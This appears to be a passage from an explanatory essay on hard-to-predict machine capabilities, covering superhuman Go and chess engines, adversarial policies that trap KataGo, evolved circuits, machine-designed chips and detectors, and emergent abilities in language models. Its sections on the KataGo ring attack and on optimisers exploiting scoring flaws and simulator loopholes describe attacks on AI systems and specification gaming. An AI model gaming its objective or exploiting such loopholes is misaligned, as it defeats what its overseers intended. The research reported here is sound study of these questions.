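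People are much worse at finding the moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to analyse more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. About 40% matched the move KataGo ranked best. If each match were independent, a professional would match ten moves in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. Real moves are not independent, since some replies are forced, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly a detailed forecast of a game would fail.

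The 40% figure is only a rough guide to how well professionals could predict KataGo. They were trying to win their own games, and most of them played before KataGo existed. A player who had studied it for years and was asked to guess its next move might do better. Some mismatches hardly matter, because several moves may be almost equally good.

So Vingean uncertainty appears in the data. But professionals find a large minority of the engine's moves without help, and in those positions the engine's skill gives it no advantage.

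### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether the world's best chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people.

They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had considered and rejected. For each position, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, v, that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected one at every step t:

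v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Among the lists that satisfied the condition, they picked the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They treated each list as a candidate concept.

Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They showed an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero some positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it got better at others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because the lists representing them were no easier to build from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games.

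Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
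| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop there too, but first used it to attack from another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. That advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

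The grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural", but they could follow the plans after seeing them. The underlying concepts were harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common.

The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that a weaker network had already been able to learn, so the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn.

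### What professional Go players learned

Professional Go is a larger test, because hundreds of players gained access to superhuman programs at about the same time. Shin and colleagues scored each move by comparing its estimated chance of winning with that of KataGo's best alternative. The quality of professional play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

Players also left known sequences earlier in the game, and professionals became much better at choosing new moves. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from known sequences scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

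The players might have memorised the program's answers without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues checked cases where memory would help little. The improvement remained when they excluded every decision that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that no one had played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

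*Computers and chess masters* describes further evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to them, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. In another study, decisions started to improve after a free program came out in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Watching AlphaGo's matches was apparently not enough, and professionals seem to have needed a program they could use to analyze their own games.

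Other measures suggest a smaller or more gradual change. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another. This interdependence peaked in professional games between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high, but it had begun to rise around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates rise as fights accumulate in the middle of a game. Professionals now play more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but they have not mastered them as the programs have.

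### Beating KataGo with a simple trap

Programs that beat every professional can still lose to a bad player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

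Their first adversary exploited the way the game ends. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo sometimes passed while a few stray enemy stones still stood in its territory. Because of those stones, KataGo lost the territory and the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too soon, a new adversary found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the best human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

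Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, which plays badly apart from the trap. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, since each player would need a higher rating than the next. Anyone who used KataGo's rating to predict its games against the adversary would have been badly wrong.

The trap is easy to understand once someone points it out. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a machine found it.

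KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, which was now searching much more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

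- KataGo's developer continued to add ring positions to its training. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42% of games at the same search setting. A separate attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% when the defender searched less.
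- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design from image recognition. It also fell for the trap.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that this was true of two attacks that looked different. Humans find all the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defences against one did not work well against others. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake that the copies share.

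### Games at piece odds

A stronger chess player can often win even in an odds game, where they start without one or more pieces. Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learns from self-play, specially for these games. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in which Leela started without a knight and won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

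Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test. Masters had long assumed that an extra rook was enough to beat any opponent in a slow game. In November 2025, strong players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for good results, while Leela played much faster.

| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
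| Knight | Grandmaster Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s per move | 83% |
| Rook | Club players to masters, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s per move | 71% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 75% |
| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s per move | 41% |

The Elo formula converts these scores into ratings. A score of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321 in the slow games. Against top grandmasters at the faster speed, it performed at a rating of 2909. From these and other games, the developers estimate that in a slow game Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it started without a knight.

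In the games in the last row of the table, Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed. Only Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, won the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day.

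The time limit makes a large difference. In the slow games at rook odds, the humans who won scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, while some who scored 90–92% lost. Few people can play that accurately with only a few seconds per move. The project expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute.

Leela also needs its opponents to make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means giving up more pawns. A program that assumed perfect replies would rate all its moves as equally hopeless. Odds games therefore measure how well Leela can exploit human limitations, and a perfect opponent would presumably beat it at rook odds every time.

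### Fixed rules and a known goal

Move 37 surprised professional commentators, but any spectator could have listed it beforehand as one of the 325 empty points on the board. AlphaGo could only choose among legal moves, all its stones were visible, and it had no way to persuade Lee to resign. The programs trained to beat KataGo could also only place stones or pass.

Spectators could be surprised by where AlphaGo put a stone, but they always knew it was trying to win. Board games therefore provide plenty of evidence about a system's capabilities and methods, but almost none about how it chooses between goals.

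Fixed rules also make chess and Go unusually easy for programs to learn. A program can play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate each one exactly and determine the winner. Treaty negotiation has no comparable simulator, so the methods that produced superhuman play in Go may work more slowly there or fail.

A professional Go player who doesn't understand one of KataGo's moves can try different replies and see what goes wrong, as often as necessary and at no risk. That probably helped professionals improve so quickly after 2017. If an AI system recommended an unfamiliar change to a country's banking rules, officials could not try every alternative and then put the economy back as it was.

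## Circuits and instruments designed by machine search

Any physical effect in a hardware design's materials can help or harm it, including effects that no engineer has considered. Since the 1990s, researchers have used search programs to design circuits and scientific instruments by changing a design, testing it and keeping the changes that help. These programs have no general intelligence, and some contain no neural network at all, but several have produced designs that specialists did not expect and struggled to explain.

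### Thompson's tone detector

In the best-known example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The experiment used a 10-by-10 corner of cells, and 1,800 bits specified their wiring. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

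This would have been easy with a clock or a few external timing components, but the circuit had neither. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
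3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Choose parents for the other 49 strings, favouring those with high scores. With 70% probability, join part of one parent's string to part of another's. Then flip an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.
5. Return to step 2.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Later circuits produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations, and the experiment took two to three weeks.

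Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells the final circuit used. Only about half had a wired path to the output. He fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not impair the circuit. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no such path. One of these produced a signal that no other cell received, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held that signal constant. He suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

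The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range that occurred during the experiment, but when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker.

In the 1996 paper, Thompson describes moving the final population of circuits to a different corner of the same chip. The previous best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another circuit was almost perfect, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. People often say that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson suspected that it would, since no two chips are exactly alike, but the paper reports only the milder test on the same chip.

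Thompson's circuit comes close to the strict definition of an alien method. Competent engineers do not design circuits this way, and even Thompson could not fully explain it. The genetic algorithm had no understanding of electronics, so it also illustrates that an agent can be cognitively uncontainable without being smarter than the people watching it.

### Radio chips that look random

Phones, car radars and satellites use radio-frequency chips, which are hard to design because the shape of the metal affects how signals travel through it. According to Kaushik Sengupta, whose group at Princeton University automates this work, designers usually build up from familiar circuits. "You're sort of limited to the human imagination," he says in the university's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

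Sengupta's group starts from the required behaviour instead. An engineer specifies how much of a signal entering at each connection should come out at each of the others, for every frequency of interest. A program then searches for a pattern of metal that behaves this way. Simulating each candidate would take too long, so the group first trains a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a pattern will behave. The program can then use the network to score thousands of patterns quickly.

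The group published a general version of the method in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, the method designed a structure 300 micrometres square in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The group had some of the designs manufactured, and they performed much as the network had predicted. Uday Khankhoje, one of the researchers, said the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition".

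The speed is easier to establish than the improvement in performance. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an earlier amplifier from the group that worked from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide range, and converted between 16% and 24.7% of the power it drew into added signal power. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that the group's layouts matched those of experienced engineers and only sometimes outperformed them.

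Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California get similarly strange layouts from a simpler search. Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that their program starts with an ordinary shape, such as a spiral, and divides the chip into tiny pixels on up to seven layers. It adds or removes metal at a random pixel, simulates the result, and undoes the change if performance does not improve. Chenna puts the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10^324. A component needs only about 1,076 pixels, each either metal or empty, to have that many layouts, since 2^1076 is roughly 10^324.

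One of these amplifiers reached a peak efficiency above 30% on less than 0.08 square millimetres of chip, according to *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why the program's designs are better than his own.

Other groups have built and tested machine-designed amplifiers this year. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) combined a neural network with a genetic algorithm to design the part that merges an amplifier's outputs. The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes a 10-watt amplifier for 5G frequencies whose connecting circuits came from a search that used no human template.

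When engineers say they cannot explain these layouts, they mean that they lack a short account that would let a person design the next layout without the program. A simulator can still calculate the currents in every piece of metal from established physical laws, and its predictions match the finished chips well enough to make the search useful. Thompson understood less about his circuit, because he could not identify the physical effect that its disconnected cells relied on.

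### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. Each of its detectors splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other, which changes how the beams combine when they return.

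Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which *Physical Review X* published in 2025. They began with a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources whose settings a program could adjust. A mirror that lets all light through is effectively absent, so changing the settings also changes the layout. The smallest version had up to 187 adjustable settings. The program improved thousands of starting designs by repeatedly adjusting these settings in the direction that made the simulated detector more sensitive. It also deleted parts that made no difference. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor.

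For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues used the same kind of optimisation on Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, adjusting more than 50 of its settings for each target. More than 50 designs still beat it, so they must have had better layouts.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
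| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up events twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive over its range, so it should detect about 69 times as many mergers.

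All these gains come from simulations, and nobody has built any of the detectors. The main comparison also leaves out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities (the spaces between pairs of mirrors), so they lengthened the cavities and optimised again. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, gives a more modest figure in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, saying that LIGO could have been 10–15% more sensitive from the start with the program's ideas.

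Adhikari says the first outputs looked "like alien things" and that he would have rejected one design as ridiculous if a student had proposed it. His team took months to understand it. They removed unnecessary parts, first automatically and then by hand, and looked for familiar mechanisms in what was left.

In the supernova design, for example, light bounces between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The light pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the light. To test whether this mattered, Krenn and colleagues made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so that light could not move them. Compared with these fixed mirrors, the moving ones amplified the signal about a thousandfold while increasing the noise only a little. Physicists already knew this effect as an optical spring, but had used it only in LIGO's standard layout.

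Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. For the least intuitive of these, the neutron-star detector, they simplified the layout, which halved its sensitivity. Their explanation therefore covers the simplified detector, not the one the program found.

### Why optimisers leave human conventions behind

Thompson explains that a human engineer would not have designed his circuit because designing it on paper would require solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon together. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts that they can understand separately and restricting how the parts affect one another. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 4,950 pairs of cells, but only 180 are immediate neighbours. A designer who allows cells to interact only through wires between neighbours can ignore the other 4,770.

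The genetic algorithm measured the output and kept changes that raised the score, whether they worked through a wire or through interference that a designer would have tried to suppress. It did not have to analyse any of these interactions. Symmetrical shapes are easier for a person to analyse, but the search that produced the radio chips likewise favoured symmetry only where it improved the signal. Training a language model also optimises a large system against a score, so the model could develop unfamiliar methods for the same reason.

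An optimiser also does not select for anything its score leaves out. Thompson scored his circuits on one chip in one room, and the winning circuit was unreliable in a colder room. He could predict this kind of weakness even though he could not predict the circuit. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them.

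Mistakes in the score cause similar trouble. Krenn and colleagues had to calculate each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because when they used fewer, the program produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies it checked. Small errors in Thompson's measuring equipment raised the scores of circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on these circuits until he corrected the scoring formula.

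Simulated worlds can contain loopholes too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents got no reward for using these objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

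The seekers' next strategy relied on a rule whose consequences the designers had not noticed. An agent holding a box could move with it even while standing on top. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, rode it across the floor to the shelter and dropped in on the hiders. The hiders eventually locked the boxes as well in response. This way of riding a box would be impossible in a real room, but anyone who watches a recording can easily see what the seekers are doing.

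Researchers can make designs easier to understand by changing what the program searches for or how it presents the results. Sengupta's group has built a system with one mode for maximum performance and another for more conventional layouts, which Electronics For You describes as easier to analyse and debug. Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived* reports that Mario Krenn's team needed days or weeks to understand experiments from an early program, MELVIN. Its successor, THESEUS, was far faster, and the team could understand its output almost at once. A more powerful search therefore does not have to produce results that are harder to understand, at least when its makers work on the problem.

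### Selected anecdotes and rediscoveries

These examples may be well known because they are strange, since searches that fail or produce something dull rarely become famous. Thompson reports that his earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave the search no credit for small improvements. Nobody can estimate from a handful of successes how often machine search produces an alien design.

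Many searches also rediscover what people already knew. Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) describes an evolved circuit that was nearly identical to a textbook inverter, which turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Even the detector that baffled Adhikari probably relied on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier.

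But no one had pursued the Russian idea in an experiment, even though thousands of people had spent 40 years thinking about LIGO. Krenn's group had a similar experience when it searched for a simpler way to entangle two particles that had never met. Entangled particles are linked so that measurements on them are correlated in a way that classical physics cannot explain. The program's design looked nothing like the standard experiment from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The design turned out to use ideas from a separate area of optics. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and confirmed that it worked.

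These cases weaken the claim that machine search leads to ideas beyond human understanding. Machine search can still find designs that experts would miss, because an expert who knows every element of a design may never try combining them. In the detector study, the vast majority of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined shared an unusual feature, which is some evidence that the results were not just luck. Each arm received its own laser light, whereas LIGO splits a single beam between its arms.

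## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

Thompson and Krenn both specified what their search programs should build. Companies mostly train language models to predict text, and have to find out afterwards what else the models can do. In 2022, researchers reported that some skills were absent from small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If skills usually appear this way, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will be able to do.

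### Two tasks from 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models did clearly better. In most of the tests, the prompt gave the model a few solved examples and a new problem to solve, with no further training.

One test covered addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they reached 68 billion. Versions of GPT-3 could not add four- and five-digit numbers until they reached the full size of 175 billion weights.

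The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and another about a loan. The full-sized GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in one direction only, and they suggested trying a model that reads in both. That change wasn't needed to beat chance, because Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, did so once it was scaled up to 540 billion weights.

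A model's size is only a rough guide to when a skill appears. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues inferred from the shape of the curves that the jumps were unpredictable. They did not compare the results with forecasts made beforehand, so their evidence shows that extending a flat line would have failed to predict the jumps, but not that nobody could have made a better forecast.

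### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of each other. If only a perfect answer counts, then:

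chance of a correct answer = *p*^*L*

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Suppose a model scores on a task only if it gets all ten steps right, and its errors are independent. Raising its accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts its average number of errors from five to two, but raises its score by only 11 percentage points. Raising its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 eliminates half as many errors but adds 49 points. On a graph of scores against model size, the skill therefore seems to appear suddenly.

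Short tests make abilities seem to appear even more suddenly. A model with a token accuracy of 0.5 answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and looking as if it can't do the task.

Multiple-choice tests can also create jumps. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% gets no marks, while one that gives it 51% gets full marks. The Brier score, which squares the gap between that probability and 1, improves only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24.

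Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit ones. The jump appeared when only perfect answers counted, but disappeared when the researchers scored each answer by how many tokens they would have to change to correct it. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest version scored above chance.

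Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the 2022 examples. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, which gave full marks either for picking the right option or for matching the correct text exactly. That figure would mean less if most of the tests used those rules anyway. The results from LaMDA are more convincing, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the same tasks were scored with the Brier score. The researchers also produced a jump in an image-recognition network by giving it credit only if it identified every handwritten digit in a set.

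Their paper explicitly allows that some abilities may emerge suddenly, and later work found cases that persisted when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, to test versions of models saved during training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they assigned to the right option, and by the Brier score. On all three measures, performance began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

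### From a smooth score to a useful skill

A user may care about the cruder measure even if a finer one improves smoothly. Someone who asks a model to copy a ten-digit account number into a payment form needs all ten digits to be right, because one wrong digit can make the payment fail or send it to the wrong account. For this job, a model whose token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95 goes from useless to unreliable, which is a real change even though the errors declined gradually.

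To predict when a model will be good enough at a task, a forecaster needs to estimate how its token accuracy on that task will rise, how long the answers are, whether mistakes tend to occur together, and how many failures the user will tolerate. Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and mistakes are independent, raising token accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the chance of a perfect answer from 13% to 37%.

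Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even in models too small to score above chance. But this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Researchers also have to think of a task before they can measure progress on it. They can plot a smooth curve for copying account numbers only if they test models on account numbers, and there may be a dangerous skill that nobody has written a test for.

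### The same training with different random numbers

Training starts from random weights. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that on many tasks, models of the same size trained on the same data can differ in skill when only the random numbers change. Models of a given size tended to either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, with few in between. Larger models succeeded more often.

An average over several training runs can make a skill seem to develop gradually even when each model either has it or lacks it. Suppose that two out of ten small models learn a skill, along with six out of ten medium-sized ones and all ten large ones. The average score rises steadily with size. A company that trains its largest model only once gets one of these outcomes, and nobody can tell from the average which it will be. Asking the finished model the same question many times would not reveal that another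 training run might have turned out differently.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of these sudden abilities in Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starting points for each. In the simplest task, the model saw a sequence that ended in 8, 9, then the same sequence again up to the 8, and had to predict the 9.

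All ten models with 160 million weights learned this, as did all ten with 410 million. Some smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so at very different points in training, though larger models were quicker on average. The probability a model gave to the correct answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually within 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

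Baherwani and colleagues examined the models' attention heads to find out what had changed. An attention head is a part of the network that determines how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied, and the model needed both heads.

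They then took the last copy that failed the task and gave it the attention patterns of the first copy that succeeded, without changing its weights. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads restored most of the missing performance. They got similar results on three other tasks, including one that requires identifying which person in a sentence receives something.

Artificial puzzles gave a clearer view because Baherwani and colleagues knew which attention patterns were correct. In one puzzle, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the model had to learn which three. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the model learned another output bit. The order in which it learned them varied with the starting point. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern from the beginning, the model learned the puzzle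 smoothly and almost at once.

The method was therefore easy enough to follow in hindsight, and the researchers could even induce it. They could also estimate how likely a model of a given size was to acquire it, but not predict when a model would do so in a particular training run. Their largest model had less than 1/400 as many weights as GPT-3, and the tasks were simple, and every model of that size learned them. Few organisations could afford to train ten copies of one of today's largest models, so it is difficult to test whether chance decides which harder skills those models acquire.

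### Attempts at advance prediction

Researchers can get early warning of a skill by fine-tuning a small model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This can bring out the skill in a much smaller model than would otherwise show it. Wei and colleagues collected results in which models with only 40 million weights benefited from fine-tuning that taught them to write out the steps of eight-digit addition. Without such help, GPT-3 had needed billions of weights for three-digit sums.

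Snell and colleagues (2024) developed a way to forecast when a skill will appear. They fine-tuned small models on varying numbers of examples, measured how the skill appeared at smaller sizes when models had more examples, and extrapolated back to no examples. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful but not very far ahead, since the full-sized GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computing power as its 13-billion-weight version.

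Ordinary scaling laws, which fit a curve to the test scores of smaller models, often fail to predict how well larger models will do on individual tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites Lourie's earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some of the others, performance falls as models grow, or falls before it rises.

Careless experiments on small models may be part of the trouble. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million weights and tried many combinations of settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. With four or 16 combinations per size, they could see no reliable scaling law even for pretraining loss, which is much more predictable than test scores. With 256, they found an accurate one. However, better tuning would not help forecast a skill on which all the small models score zero.

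Some researchers relate skills to pretraining loss instead of model size. Lourie and colleagues describe work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their designs differ. Developers who know what one model could do at a certain loss can predict what another model trained on the same data will do at that loss. They can't use this method to predict capabilities at a loss that no model has reached.

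### Giving small models hints

If a small model scores zero on a test, researchers can make the test easier until the model scores above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this in three ways: showing the model the beginning of a worked solution, showing it a solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence its choice of each token. A hint level *H* records how much help the model gets, with zero meaning none.

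Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They combined the two in one formula, which in its simplest version is:

accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

*C* is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, or of the number of weights. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the data. The full version also lets accuracy stay at a minimum until the skill appears, and level off below 100%. If seeing half of the solution helps as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, a small model's score with that hint indicates how a model trained with 100 times the computing power would do without one.

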